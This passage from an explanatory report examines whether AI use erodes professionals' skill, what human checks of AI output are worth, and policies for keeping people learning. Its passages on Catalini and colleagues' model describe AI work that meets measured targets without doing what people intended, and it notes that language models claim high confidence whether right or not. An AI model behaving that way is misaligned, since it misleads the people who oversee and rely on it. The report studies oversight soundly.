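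People can also fail to use a skill they still have while they are working with AI. *When AI Builds Skill, and When It Erodes It* (Tsipursky, 2026) describes an experiment with 758 consultants. On 18 tasks that suited the AI, those who used it worked faster and better. On one problem that the researchers chose because the AI would get it wrong, consultants with AI were 19% less likely to reach the right answer than those without it. The two groups had the same background, and the experiment was too short for anyone to lose their skills, so the consultants with AI presumably could have solved the problem more often but followed bad advice.

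While professionals leave a skill unused, the people who depend on their checking are as badly off as if the skill were lost. Disuse should be easier to correct than loss, because it requires a change in working conditions rather than years of retraining. The colonoscopy studies cannot show how much of the problem is disuse, because none of them tested whether doctors did better when they had a special reason to be careful.

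### Patent lawyers with an AI drafting tool

*Does AI Assistance Enhance or Erode Expertise?* (Autor, Rodchenko and colleagues, 2026) avoided the main weakness of the Polish study by assigning AI at random. The experiment enrolled 133 patent lawyers at 11 American firms. Two thirds got an AI tool for drafting patents, and the rest got it after the study ended. After 10 days and again after 90, the lawyers drafted patents from a fictional inventor's papers. Patent attorneys from an independent firm graded the drafts without knowing who had used AI.

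In *AI improved patent drafts, but lasting skill gains depended on experience*, Nordqvist (2026) found that AI improved lawyers' patent drafts by 0.34 standard deviations after 10 days and by 0.38 after 90. An improvement of 0.38 would lift an average lawyer above about 65% of those working without AI. Lawyers with less than seven years of experience improved their drafts more than senior ones.

After 90 days, all the lawyers also reviewed and marked up a patent without AI. Senior lawyers who had been using AI scored 0.45 standard deviations higher than those who had not. Among juniors, the average scores did not differ. In Google Research's *Does better work always mean better workers?*, Autor and Rodchenko add that juniors who had been using AI had more strong results and more weak ones.

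Three months of AI use left senior lawyers better at judging a patent without it, which is evidence against the simple claim that AI erodes skill. They may have improved because they spent that time checking AI drafts. The test only had them review a patent, so it doesn't show whether they could still write one from scratch as well as before.

Juniors who had worked with AI did about as well on the unaided test as those who had worked without it, which does not mean that they learned nothing. The result is also very uncertain. A Korean-language forum summary of the paper, *Google과 NBER이 공개한 특허변호사 133명과 AI의 협업 실험 결과* (2026), reports that only 24 juniors took the test, seven of whom had worked without AI. With groups of 17 and seven, the margin of error is roughly 0.9 standard deviations in either direction, so juniors may have gained as much as their senior colleagues, or lost as much. Autor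 told Lichtenberg (2026), in *The economist behind the 'China shock' says AI is a paradoxical 'skill-disequalizer'*, that AI equalises performance but not skill. The evidence that it does not equalise skill is thin.

Only 91 of the 133 lawyers completed every part of the study. If juniors who struggled with the tool were more likely to drop out, for example, the results would make juniors look better than they were. The trial's public registration also describes training in how best to use AI for patents, so the results may depend on the training as well as the tool.

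Lichtenberg reports that Google conducted the experiment, paid its direct costs and supplied the tool, which was then unreleased. All six of Autor's co-authors are Google employees, Autor is a visiting fellow there, and the 11 law firms draft patents for Google. The company told Lichtenberg that Autor had done the research independently as part of his fellowship. Random assignment and blind grading limit a sponsor's influence on the scores, and the finding on juniors does little to promote the tool. It would still be valuable for researchers without a stake in the product to repeat the study, preferably with many more juniors.

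### Programmers and consultants who did not learn

Two other experiments gave people AI for work that was new to them, and so could measure whether people gained a skill but not whether they lost one.

In Shen and Tamkin's trial, mentioned earlier, 52 software engineers did a basic coding task. All of them could search the web, and half could also use an AI assistant. *Is AI ruining our skills?* (Lenharo, 2026) reports that in a quiz afterwards, those with AI scored 50% on average and those without it scored 67%. The gap was particularly large on questions about diagnosing errors in code, the skill they would need to check an AI's work.

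The researchers work for Anthropic, which sells AI coding tools, so the result went against their employer's commercial interest. Anthropic's *How AI assistance impacts the formation of coding skills* (2026) also reports that people who used the AI for explanations did not have lower scores. But participants chose how to use it, and those who asked for explanations may already have been keener to learn. The quiz also covered only one short task, and engineers who work with the same code every day might catch up later.

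In *Generative AI and the Temporary Upskilling of Knowledge Workers*, Wiles, Krayer and colleagues gave 573 BCG consultants data science problems that would normally go to a specialist. Some had ChatGPT and a short training session in using it, while the others learned to use Stack Overflow and similar public resources. ChatGPT raised scores by 49 percentage points in coding, 20 in statistics and 17 in prediction, on a scale set by the work of professional data scientists.

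When the consultants then answered technical questions without ChatGPT, those who had used it did no better than the others. Wiles and colleagues compare AI to an exoskeleton, a wearable frame that makes people stronger only while they wear it. But the consultants who had used ChatGPT also did no worse, even though the others had spent the same time working things out with less help. Each consultant worked on two 90-minute problems, which is not much time to learn data science by any method.

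In the same experiment, consultants who had used ChatGPT were afterwards worse than the others at guessing which problems it could solve, and more overconfident about its abilities. This result bears more directly on checking AI. The consultants had just seen ChatGPT help them with difficult work, which may have misled them about where it fails. The experiment used GPT-4, so it cannot show how well people judge the limits of today's much stronger models. Some of the study's authors work for BCG and one works for OpenAI, which makes ChatGPT.

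### People who kept what they learned

AI can also teach people skills they keep when it is unavailable. Tsipursky describes a study of 5,172 customer-support agents whose employer introduced an AI that suggested replies during conversations. The agents resolved 15% more problems per hour on average, and newer and less skilled agents improved most. When the AI was temporarily out of service, agents who had been using it kept some of their gains. Less experienced agents had apparently learned stronger colleagues' ways of communicating from the AI's suggestions.

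The outages were not randomly assigned, and the study covers one kind of work at one firm. But it followed people through real work rather than a session of a few hours, and found that their skills improved. Tsipursky suggests that the agents learned because they could revise a suggestion, see how the customer reacted and use the experience in the next conversation. Programmers who paste in a finished solution get less of this practice. The explanation is plausible, but no experiment has yet directly compared the two ways of working in these jobs.

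Customer support also differs from the work where checking AI matters most. A support agent soon sees whether a reply has calmed an angry customer, while a doctor who overlooks an adenoma may not find out for years. Agents can also learn good phrases from an AI without learning to recognise when it is wrong.

Research on calculators gives some reason for optimism. Margondai and colleagues cite reviews of 79 and 54 classroom studies, which found that calculators improved students' arithmetic and problem-solving. But these students were still being taught mathematics, and a working calculator does not make plausible mistakes that its user has to catch. Margondai and colleagues consider it an open question whether generative AI will have the same effect, because it can also take over the reasoning itself.

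Evidence from non-AI automation is less encouraging. Lenharo reports on accountants who had used an automated system for more than ten years. When it was taken away, they had forgotten how to do several routine tasks. This is a better example of lost skill than the Polish study, because ten years is long enough to forget and the accountants presumably wanted to get their work done.

Margondai and colleagues write that automation in aviation has left pilots' manual skills largely intact but weakened their ability to keep track of a situation, diagnose a failure and decide what to do next. Budzyń and co-authors cite a different study, in which manual skills also declined. If the first pattern holds for AI, people may lose the skills needed to notice and correct its errors before they lose the ability to do routine work, and a test of routine work would then miss the most important loss.

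### From individuals to a whole profession

All of these studies test individuals, but a profession's ability to catch AI errors also depends on what share of its members are experienced. Suppose 80% of reviewers are experienced and catch 70% of AI errors, while the other 20% are beginners who catch 30%. If they share the work equally, they catch 62% of errors overall. If the share of experienced reviewers falls to 60% because too few beginners have become experts, the overall rate drops to 54%. A study that followed the same people over time would find no decline, because nobody has lost any skill.

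Individual scores also don't measure whether reviewers who learned from the same AI miss the same errors. If they do, a second reviewer catches few errors that the first missed.

No study yet measures whether a profession as a whole has become worse at catching AI's errors. The colonoscopy studies counted growths, not AI mistakes that doctors had corrected. The patent lawyers' review and the programmers' questions about faulty code come closer, but each tested a small group once. Colonoscopy trainees have taken part in five randomised trials, but the review *Artificial Intelligence-Assisted Colonoscopy Improves Adenoma Detection by Trainee and Less-Experienced Endoscopists* still treats the effect of AI on their later unaided work as an open question.

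To measure the change, a professional body could have a random sample of its members take the test of known AI errors described earlier, without using AI, every few years. It would need to repeat some errors in every round so that results were comparable, and add new ones as AI systems began to fail in different ways. It would also need to record which errors each person missed, not just their score, to find out whether more members were missing the same ones. A second version with a reward for accuracy would help separate lost skill from lack of effort. The first round is the most urgent, because a profession that waits until nearly all its members have worked with AI for years will have no earlier results for comparison.

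## Who pays to check AI, and what is a human check worth once AI is better?

A profession that knows how many AI errors its members can catch must still decide which answers are worth checking. A check pays for itself when

error rate × chance of catching the error × loss from the error

is greater than the cost of the check.

Suppose an AI is wrong once in 200 cases, a checker catches 60% of its errors and each check costs $40. An error that gets through costs the user $5,000 and society as a whole, including the user, $50,000. A check is worth 1/200 × 60% × $5,000 = $15 to the user, who will not pay $40 for it. It is worth $150 to society, which loses $110 on average each time the user skips it.

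| The AI is wrong once in | Worth of a check to the user | Worth to everyone | What happens if a check costs $40 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50 cases | $60 | $600 | The user checks |
| 200 cases | $15 | $150 | The user skips a check worth making |
| 2,000 cases | $1.50 | $15 | Routine checking is no longer worth it for anyone |

The user stops checking once errors are rarer than one in 75, but society gains from checking until they are rarer than one in 750. Only between those two rates does the user skip checks that would benefit society, so this problem can appear as AI improves and disappear as it improves further.

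That conclusion assumes that the jobs stay the same. People may give a better AI longer jobs, and the value of a check depends on the error rate for the whole job. An AI that gets one step in 2,000 wrong makes at least one error in 4.9% of 100-step jobs. If such an error still costs society $50,000, checking the whole job is worth up to about $1,460. Margondai and colleagues cite an analysis by Ord in which the tasks that AI systems completed 80% of the time were only about a quarter as long as those they completed half the time.

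### Why rare errors are harder to catch

A reviewer's chance of catching an error may also fall as errors become rarer. Someone who checks 5,000 cases a year sees 25 errors if the AI is wrong once in 200 cases, but only two or three if it is wrong once in 2,000. If lack of practice cuts her catch rate from 60% to 30%, each check is worth $7.50 to society instead of $15. Lovett traces this argument to Bainbridge, who wrote in 1983 that automation increases the need for human skill while reducing the opportunity to develop it.

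Reviewers may also stop looking carefully. According to *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026), people who must approve every decision start to rubber-stamp them when the volume is high. It recommends training reviewers on cases known to be wrong and ensuring that overruling the AI does not harm their careers. Planting one such case among every 100 would add about 40 cents to the cost of each real check and give the reviewer 50 more errors a year to practise on. The planted errors would have to resemble the AI's real ones, or she would learn to catch the wrong things.

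A reviewer also catches fewer errors by judging whether an answer looks right than by checking whether it is right. Suppose a quick look costs the user $2 and catches 10% of errors, which is worth $2.50 to them. The user gains 50 cents from the quick look but would lose $25 on a thorough check. Society would gain $23 from the quick look and $110 from the thorough check. The user therefore chooses the quick look, and every answer is recorded as reviewed by a person even though 90% of errors get through.

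In the workshops described in *Design Considerations for Human Oversight of AI* (2025), people had to oversee an AI that graded students' tests. Most began by grading all the tests themselves and comparing the results, which used up most of the time the AI was meant to save. They later thought it more realistic to check only some of the tests, and one group also suggested skimming the answers. They wanted to focus on unusual answers and on tests with zero or full marks, where they expected the AI to do worse. This is a sensible way to limit the work if they are right about where the AI fails.

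Skimming probably becomes less useful as AI improves, because the errors that remain are more likely to look right. Catalini and colleagues give the example of software that passes all its tests but contains a hidden security flaw. Programmers can review AI-written code line by line, but Murray notes in *Seeing real value from AI* that AI now produces more code than anyone can realistically audit, and that it often ships anyway.

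### A race between two costs

Catalini and colleagues built a model of the whole economy around this difference between producing work and checking it. They rank tasks from 0 to 1 by how hard they are to automate. For task *i*, the two costs are

cost to automate = *i*/*K*

cost to verify = *wt*/*S*

Here *K* stands for computing power and the knowledge that AI can draw on, and *w* is the human wage. The feedback time *t* is how long it takes to find out whether the work was good, which may be milliseconds for a programming error and years for an investment in a new company. *S* is the stock of experience that lets people judge work before the results are in. It grows only through practice, whereas investment can increase *K* quickly.

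Firms automate a task if automation costs less than the wage *w*, and can afford to verify the result if verification costs less than their budget *B*. These two conditions divide tasks into four zones. The table shows the share of tasks in each zone in a made-up example, where *w* and *B* are both 1 and feedback times are spread evenly from 0 to 8 years at every level of difficulty. *K* starts at 0.5 and *S* at 4. *K* then rises to 0.8, and later *S* falls to 2.

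| Zone | Cheap to automate? | Affordable to verify? | At first | With better AI | After experience halves |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Safe Industrial Zone | Yes | Yes | 25% | 40% | 20% |
| Runaway Risk Zone | Yes | No | 25% | 40% | 60% |
| Human Artisan Zone | No | Yes | 25% | 10% | 5% |
| Pure Tacit Zone | No | No | 25% | 10% | 15% |

Better AI initially increases both the amount of work that firms can safely automate and the amount they are tempted to automate without checking. The loss of experience then makes half of the safe work risky to automate.

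In the model, experience (*S*) grows with the time people spend on practical work or simulated practice, and a fixed share of it fades each year. If people spend 40% of their time this way and lose 10% of their experience a year, *S* settles at 0.4/0.1 = 4. If AI cuts that time in half, *S* eventually falls to 2, getting halfway there in about seven years. Spending the lost hours on simulated practice would keep it at 4.

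Firms use AI in the Runaway Risk Zone because they keep the savings while others bear much of the harm. Catalini and colleagues call this harm the "Trojan Horse" externality. It consists of work that meets every measured target but does not do what people wanted. Its amount is

(1 − *τ*)(1 − *s*)*L*

where *L* is the amount of AI work, *s* is the share of it that people verify, and *τ* is alignment, the extent to which the AI does what people intend. If *s* is 60% and *τ* is 90%, then 4% of AI work is of this kind. If firms double their use of AI without adding checkers, *s* falls to 30% and the amount of such work rises to three and a half times its earlier level.

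### What the model proves and what it assumes

The equations give four results. As computing power grows without limit, AI becomes cheaper than people at every task, while experience still limits what people can verify. When AI takes over practical work and people get no other practice, their experience declines and they can verify less. A wider gap between what AI can do and what people can verify makes alignment settle at a lower level. Larger checking budgets, more simulated practice and faster feedback each increase how much people can verify or leave it unchanged.

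Catalini and colleagues assume the rest, including the formulas for the two costs and the claim that people practise less as AI spreads. They take wages, checking budgets and the growth of computing power as given. They also assume a large penalty when AI checks AI, because the two systems may miss the same errors. We can therefore use the model to find the direction of each change's effect, but not how likely the economy is to become "hollow", their term for one with high measured output and little real benefit.

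Some of the model's assumptions are doubtful. In the model, people gain no experience from checking AI, yet the senior patent lawyers in the trial described earlier became better at unaided review after three months of working with AI. The basic model also holds the wage fixed, so experience always makes checking cheaper. In an extension that Catalini and colleagues only sketch, the best experts' pay rises faster than their speed. If someone with four times the experience earns eight times as much and checks in a quarter of the time, each check costs twice as much.

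The equation for alignment measures the gap as the share of tasks that AI can do cheaply minus the share that people can afford to verify. In the first column of percentages in the table, both shares are 50%, so the gap is zero and the equation predicts that alignment eventually becomes perfect, even though nobody can afford to verify half of the automated work. Catalini and colleagues acknowledge that the risk comes from this unverified work and use the gap only as a rough gauge. The four zones are a better guide to where checking will fail than the predictions about alignment.

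### When a human check makes things worse

Neither the checking rule nor the model accounts for a checker replacing right answers with wrong ones. In 10,000 cases, an AI that is wrong once in 200 makes 50 errors, and the checker corrects 30 of them. If she also overturns 1% of the right answers, she adds about 100 errors, bringing the total to about 120. To avoid adding errors overall, she must overturn no more than about one right answer in 330. If the AI is wrong only once in 2,000 cases, the limit is about one in 3,300.

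Experiments suggest that adding a person often worsens results when the AI is better at the task. *When Are Combinations of Humans and AI Useful?* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2024) combined the results of 106 experiments. People with AI did better than people alone, but on average they did 0.23 standard deviations worse than the better of the two alone. Adding a person lowered performance by 0.54 standard deviations where the AI was better, while adding the AI raised it by 0.46 where the person was better.

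In one of those experiments, an AI recognised fake hotel reviews 73% of the time, people alone 55% of the time, and people with the AI's help 69% of the time. The AI was also right 73% of the time when classifying pictures of birds, but people alone were right 81% of the time and people with its help 90% of the time. Vaccaro and colleagues suggest that people who are good at a task are also good at knowing when to trust the AI.

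Most of those experiments used older kinds of AI. In *AutoAnalysis*, Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone (2026) repeated the analysis for generative AI with 420 papers, almost none of which were in the earlier analysis, and found the same pattern. People with AI did better than people alone by 0.53 standard deviations, but worse than the better of people alone and AI alone by 0.35. The second figure comes from the small minority of comparisons that also tested the AI alone. In *Humans incorrectly reject confident accusatory AI judgments* (2025), people who saw a lie-detection model's predictions were right only 76% of the time, but would have been right 90% of the time if they had accepted every prediction.

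Professional training does not necessarily teach people when to rely on AI. *Combining Human Expertise with Artificial Intelligence* (Agarwal, Moehring and colleagues, 2026) studied 227 radiologists who diagnosed chest X-rays with and without an AI that was more accurate than 78% of them. Seeing the AI's predictions improved their diagnoses when the AI was confident and worsened them when it was uncertain, with no improvement on average.

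The radiologists gave the AI's predictions too little weight. They also treated those predictions as separate evidence, although they and the AI were looking at the same X-ray. A shadow on the image could mislead both, in which case their agreement would be no evidence that they were right. Agarwal and colleagues calculate that, unless radiologists can learn to avoid these mistakes, most cases should go either to a radiologist alone or to the AI alone, and few to a radiologist who sees the AI's prediction.

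This is strong evidence against having a person approve every AI answer, but it does not show that experts have become unnecessary. Most chest conditions have no definitive test, so the researchers in the radiology experiment measured accuracy against the combined opinions of five experienced specialists. Without such specialists, nobody could have established that the AI was better than most radiologists.

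### Asking people only where they help

A person who is less accurate than an AI overall may still be more accurate when the AI is unsure. *Designing Human-AI Collaboration* (Agarwal, Moehring and Wolitzky, 2026) tested this with members of the public who judged whether statements were true. The AI, GPT-4o, estimated the probability that each statement was true.

| Who decides | Share of statements judged correctly |
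|---|---|
| People alone | 68.9% |
| People who see the AI's assessment every time | 72.3% |
| The AI alone | 73.3% |
| The AI when it is confident, otherwise people who do not see its assessment | 74.7% |
| The AI when it is confident, otherwise people who see its assessment | 74.9% |

When the AI put the chance that a statement was true at 50%, people were right 62% of the time. When the AI was certain that a statement was true, people spent about 40% less time checking and were less accurate than if they had always agreed with it. Letting the AI decide the cases it was confident about therefore improved accuracy and cut the average human time per statement by 55%.

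The benefit may not last. Agarwal and colleagues estimate that with GPT-5.6 Sol, a much stronger model, the best system would still send some statements to people but would be only negligibly more accurate than the AI alone. That estimate applies to members of the public checking facts from Wikipedia. Specialists may have more to add, especially if they know something the AI does not. In the radiology experiment, seeing the patient's clinical history improved diagnoses, and the AI had not learned from such histories, partly because of privacy rules.

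Selective checking also requires a reliable measure of the AI's confidence. Agarwal and colleagues could adjust GPT-4o's probabilities because they had about 42,000 statements with known answers. Margondai and colleagues cite research finding that when language models describe their confidence in words, they tend to claim 80–100% whether they are right or not. A system that relied on such claims would send very few of its errors to a person.

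People can also follow the AI too readily in the cases that need their judgement. *Toward Human-AI Complementarity Across Diverse Tasks* (2026) looked at 122 questions on which an AI had low confidence. Help based on the AI's top two answers raised people's accuracy by 17.4 percentage points where the AI was right, but did not significantly raise it on the 76 questions where the AI was wrong.

An independent opinion can be useful even if nobody should act on it directly. Suppose an AI answers yes-or-no questions and is wrong once in 200 cases, while a person who has not seen its answers is right 90% of the time. If their errors are unrelated, they will disagree in about 1,040 of 10,000 cases. The AI will be right in 995 of these, so the person should not overrule it. But the disagreements will also include 45 of the AI's 50 errors. A specialist who examines only the disagreements will find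 an AI error in about one case in 23, instead of one in 200.

Somebody must pay for all those first opinions. If the specialist charges $40 and catches 60% of the errors she sees, the arrangement benefits society as long as a first opinion costs less than about $130, but it benefits the user only if a first opinion costs less than about $9. Selective checking lets the same amount of human judgement cover more cases, but checking is still worth less to the user than to society.

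The gains also shrink if the person and the AI tend to make the same errors. In an interview with the MIT Initiative on the Digital Economy, Moehring suggests training AI to focus on information that people overlook, so that the two bring different evidence. Another approach is to give people and AI different parts of a job. Vaccaro and colleagues found better results in experiments that divided the work this way, although those experiments may have differed in other ways.

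### Experts as insurance

The checking rule treats errors as independent. But every copy of an AI system can fail in the same way at the same time, so catching one error may help prevent thousands of others. Lovett describes a profession's experts as collective insurance against such failures. Catalini and colleagues give the example of Zillow Offers, a house-buying business that collapsed in 2021 after its pricing model systematically overvalued homes.

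Suppose hospitals use one AI to read 10 million scans a year, and it is wrong once in 2,000 cases on average. It could make 5,000 unrelated errors every year. Or it could make none for nine years and 50,000 in the tenth, when a faulty update makes it misread one kind of scan. With the costs from the first example, checking every scan would cost $400 million a year and prevent $150 million in losses, counting only the errors that the checkers catch.

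Checking a random sample of one scan in 1,000 would cost $400,000 a year. In the tenth year, the sample would contain about 50 errors, of which the checkers would catch 30, including seven or eight in the first three months. If those seven or eight were enough to reveal the fault and the developer then corrected it, hospitals would avoid about 37,500 errors. At $50,000 per error, that would save nearly $1.9 billion once a decade, or about $190 million a year. The saving would be smaller if patients' results soon revealed the fault anyway.

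A single hospital with 10,000 scans a year would have to check all of them to get a sample of the same size, at a cost of $400,000. Its patients' share of the saving would be less than $200,000, and the hospital itself might bear only a tenth of the losses. If 1,000 hospitals shared one sample, each would pay $400.

This argument justifies fewer experts than it may seem to. Two people who each review 5,000 scans a year could examine the whole sample. But if the fault forced hospitals to switch the AI off, they would need 2,000 people working at that speed to read the scans. The case for keeping a large reserve of experts therefore depends on how long the AI might be unavailable and whether another system could replace it.

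It also depends on how likely a shared failure is, which is hard to learn from experience. Ten years without one is still consistent, at the 95% confidence level, with a chance of up to 26% a year. Experts are also not good insurance if they learned their field from the same AI and share its blind spots.

### When a machine can do the checking

In some fields a machine can check AI without sharing its blind spots. A proof checker such as Lean is a program that tests whether each step of a mathematical proof follows from earlier steps and accepted rules. Either a person or an AI can write the proof, but it must be in a formal language. If such a check costs $1 and catches every faulty step, the user in the first example has enough reason to run it even when the AI is wrong only once in 2,000 cases, because the check is still worth $2.50 to that user.

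On 6 October 2026, OpenAI released 722 mathematical manuscripts by an unreleased AI model, with solutions or progress on 372 problems. It withdrew three of them the next day because of a sign error (Retraction Watch, October 2026, *OpenAI withdraws three preprints a day after releasing 722 manuscripts*). About 45% of the manuscripts came with machine-checkable proof code, according to the Xena Project (November 2026, *...and the proof is checked in Lean*).

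That leaves nearly 400 manuscripts without such code. If a mathematician needed two weeks to check each one, the job would take about 16 working years. For the manuscripts with code, a computer can check the reasoning, and people need only confirm that the formal statement matches the claim in the manuscript. This still takes expertise, because the computer would accept a valid proof of the wrong statement, but a statement is usually much shorter than its proof.

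AI can also reduce the work of checking a proof by writing the formal version itself. OpenAI had a Lean version of its October proof of the local smoothing conjecture one day after finding the proof. This weakens Catalini and colleagues' assumption that verification remains tied to scarce human time, at least in mathematics. They do recognise that some results, such as mathematical proofs and the folded shapes of proteins, are much easier to check than to produce.

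Most professional work has nothing like a proof checker.

| Field | What can check an AI's answer | What remains uncertain |
|---|---|---|
| Mathematics | A proof checker | Whether the formal statement is the intended one |
| Software | Automated tests, and sometimes formal proofs | Whether the tests and requirements cover what matters |
| Protein structure | Laboratory experiments | Whether the protein behaves the same way in the body |
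| Chest radiology | Other specialists, and sometimes a later test | The right diagnosis in many cases |
| Business strategy and economic policy | Results that arrive years later | What would have happened under a different decision |

In medicine, law, business and government, a second AI can look for inconsistencies and missing evidence, but it cannot certify an answer the way Lean certifies a proof. Catalini and colleagues say checking is especially expensive in corporate strategy, economic policy and investment in new companies, because someone has to remain accountable for the outcome for years. During that time, even unsound AI advice can produce good quarterly figures and persuasive reports.

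## Could AI advice be limited or redesigned so that people keep learning?

Where no machine can certify an AI's answers, people have to keep learning enough to judge them. In the most drastic proposal for keeping people learning, Acemoglu and colleagues would have a regulator make AI advice worse.

### A moratorium, then a cap

In one model, accurate AI advice can make people study so much less that general knowledge falls past a tipping point and disappears. A regulator can block the advice or add random noise to it, which economists call garbling.

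The best policy in the model has two phases. The regulator first blocks all AI advice, so that people study more and general knowledge recovers. It then allows advice again but permanently caps its accuracy at the level that gives the highest long-run welfare. The first phase may be necessary because AI advice raises the tipping point, so a community that knows too little to recover under the cap may still recover with no advice. If the community already knows enough to recover under the cap, the regulator can skip the first phase.

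Take the earlier community with an elasticity of effort of 6, and suppose that a thousand times as many people share what they learn.

| Precision of advice allowed | Both facts right in the long run |
|---|---|
| 0 | 58% |
| 0.5 | 66% |
| 1 | 69% |
| 1.4 | 62% |
| 1.5 or more | 0% |

The regulator would cap precision at about 1. A moratorium would be needed only if the stock of general knowledge had already fallen below about 0.03.

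In the original, smaller community, even slightly accurate advice lowers long-run welfare, so the best cap is zero and the moratorium never ends. Suppose that after three generations of using an AI with a precision of 0.8, this community's stock has fallen from 1 to 0.41. The table shows how often people would get both facts right if the community kept or banned the AI.

| Generation after the decision | AI kept | AI banned |
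|---|---|---|
| 1 | 39% | 33% |
| 2 | 36% | 33% |
| 3 | 34% | 33% |
| 4 | 32% | 33% |
| 10 | 24% | 36% |
| 20 | 19% | 42% |
| Long run | 0% | 47% |

The ban makes the first three generations worse off. Acemoglu and colleagues judge policies by average welfare over an endless future, so these losses would not affect their judgment even if they lasted 300 generations. A planner who gave each generation half the weight of the one before would keep the AI.

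The ban also has to come in time. If it began two generations later, the stock would already have dropped to 0.29, below the tipping point without AI of 0.32, and even a permanent ban would fail.

The MIT Stone Center describes the two-phase policy as necessary in general, but the proof covers only communities with an elasticity above 4. Below 4 there is no tipping point, so a cap alone would be enough. Since nobody has measured the elasticity in any profession, a regulator could not tell whether a moratorium would rescue a field or only deprive it of good advice.

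### The cost of worse advice, and who would enforce it

Capping an AI's precision does immediate harm. Suppose doctors start with a precision of 1 about each patient and an AI adds 8. Without a cap, the doctors would misjudge the particular case of about 3 patients in 1,000. If a regulator cut the AI's precision to 1, the doctors would misjudge about 157. Some of those mistakes would be harmless, but others would be missed cancers.

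Kallel and El Louadi doubt that anyone could enforce such a rule. No developer gains by making its product worse, and one that did so alone would lose customers to its rivals. Governments would therefore have to act together. But a country with the leading AI models has little interest in limiting them, and countries have only weak ways to check on one another. Accuracy is also hard to define in a regulation, because the same system may be excellent on common diseases and poor on rare ones.

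Users could also remove much of the noise by asking repeatedly and averaging the answers. Advice with a precision of 8 has an error variance of 0.125, so the regulator would add noise with a variance of 0.875 to bring the total to 1. If the noise were drawn anew each time, a user who averaged ten answers would get a precision of about 4.7. To prevent this, the regulator would have to make sure that everyone who asked about a case got the same distorted answer.

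Kallel and El Louadi think limits on AI advice are more realistic in single sectors, since several professions already restrict how their members give advice. They also suggest usage warnings like those on medicines. Because a warning leaves good advice available, it does little to change the incentive to rely on that advice.

### Recommendations that make some users explore

Milder designs change what an AI tells particular users instead of making all its advice worse. *Implementing the “Wisdom of the Crowd”* (Kremer, Mansour and Perry, 2014) studies a recommender whose users arrive one at a time, choose once and care only about their own result. Only the recommender sees how each choice turned out.

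Suppose an AI advises mechanics who all face the same fault and have two possible repairs. Repair A is equally likely to save 2, 6 or 8 hours, and repair B is equally likely to save 0 or 10. A given repair saves every mechanic the same amount of time, but nobody knows how much until somebody tries it. A saves 5.3 hours on average and B saves 5, so the first mechanic chooses A.

If the AI keeps the first mechanic's result secret, every later mechanic chooses A for the same reason he did. If it publishes the result, the second mechanic tries B only if A saved 2 hours. If A saved 6 or 8 hours, nobody ever tries B, even though B might have saved 10.

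The AI can do better by giving only a recommendation. It tells the second mechanic to use B if A saved 2 or 6 hours. He can't tell which, so he expects only 4 hours from A and is willing to try B. If A saved 8 hours, the AI recommends A to him and B to the third mechanic. She follows the advice because it is equally likely that the second mechanic tried B and found it saves 10 hours. By the time the fourth mechanic arrives, the AI knows which repair is better.

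| What the AI reveals | Average hours saved by later mechanics |
|---|---|
| Nothing | 5.3 |
| Every result | 6.7 |
| Only a recommendation | 7.7 |

However many mechanics follow, at most two try something the AI expects to be worse. But the method would fail if A were certain to save more than 5 hours, because no mechanic would then have any reason to try B.

It can also fail if users see each other's choices. A third mechanic who saw the second use A would know that A had saved 8 hours, and would refuse to try B. Bahar, Smorodinsky and Tennenholtz (2015), in *Economic Recommendation Systems*, show that the method can fail even if each person sees only the choice just before theirs. They design another method that works in large groups, as long as most people see few others.

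Kremer and colleagues give the real example of Waze, a navigation app. Its president has acknowledged that the app sometimes sends a driver down a road because it has no information about traffic there. If Waze did this too often, drivers would stop using it.

Che and Hörner (2017), in *Recommender Systems as Mechanisms for Social Learning*, calculate how often is too often. In their example, a new product is good with probability *p* and worth 1 to a user if it is good and nothing if it is bad. Trying it costs *c*, which is more than *p*, so nobody would try it unprompted. The recommender's own research confirms a share *r* of good products and never confirms a bad one. When the research finds nothing, the recommender can still persuade at most this share of the first users to try the product:

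(1 − *c*)*rp* / (*c*(1 − *rp*) − *p*(1 − *r*))

If *p* is 0.45, *c* is 0.5 and *r* is 2/9, the share is one half. A user who receives a recommendation has a 50% chance of getting a good product, which just covers the cost. If the recommender recommended the product to everyone, the chance would fall to 45% and nobody would follow the recommendation.

The early users' experience helps later users. If the recommender values the second group's welfare at 90% of the first group's, total welfare rises from 0.095 to 0.124. If *r* were zero, the formula would give zero, because users would have no reason to believe any recommendation. Che and Hörner find that a good recommender starts with few such recommendations, makes more as they become more credible, and stops when the product has gone too long without a success.

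These designs produce new evidence about what works, which people who only copy don't, but they do much less to build independent expertise. The mechanics end up with the better repair, but only the AI has the record of why it is better, and none of them is better able to judge its next recommendation. The designs also depend on withholding information from users, which would be unacceptable in medicine, where patients have to agree to an experiment.

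Sgroi (2002) considers a more open arrangement, in which some people must decide before they can see others' choices. As in the earlier example of eleven people, their independent judgements are more useful together than the choices of a crowd that copies. But those who decide alone are right slightly less often than if they could copy, so it would be fair to rotate the job. Each month, a different group of doctors in a hospital could diagnose patients before the AI did, which would give them practice and leave a record of their own diagnoses.

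People who have to answer before seeing the AI's advice may still only guess. In Acemoglu and colleagues' model, people decide how hard to study before the advice arrives, and they study less because they know it is coming.

### What to show people who will relax

An AI could also withhold some of its information so that people stay alert. Agarwal and colleagues developed a method for telling whether this improves decisions. It requires measuring only *V*(*x*), which is how often people judge a statement correctly after seeing an AI's estimate, *x*, of the probability that it is true.

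In their fact-checking experiment, people were right about 73% of the time when the AI gave a statement a 24% chance of being true, 64% when it gave 57%, and 79% when it gave 81%. Suppose an AI gives 42 statements a 24% chance and 58 statements an 81% chance. People who see these figures will judge about 76 of the 100 statements correctly. If the AI instead shows them only the average, 57%, for every statement, they will judge 64 correctly.

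Blurring the advice did harm here because *V* was lowest in the middle and rose towards both ends. People made less effort when the AI was confident, but the information was worth more than the lost effort. However, Agarwal and colleagues cite a study by Dell'Acqua in which people with less precise AI advice made better decisions because they paid more attention.

In the experiment, however, telling people only whether a statement was probably false, uncertain or probably true worked about as well as giving the exact probability.

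These arrangements aim for accuracy today, which can conflict with learning. The most accurate one let the AI decide every case it was confident about, so people got no practice on those cases. Agarwal and colleagues predicted from their first round of data that accuracy would be 7.8 percentage points lower if people judged every statement without help, and they then measured a gap of 6 points. Setting aside a random tenth of cases for unaided judgement would therefore lower accuracy by 0.6 to 0.8 points. People could avoid this loss by recording their own judgement and then using the AI's answer anyway, which would take only extra time.

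The same method could account for learning, since it allows a designer to value effort as well as accuracy. But someone would first have to decide how much an hour of practice is worth to people other than the person practising.

### What studies of students have found

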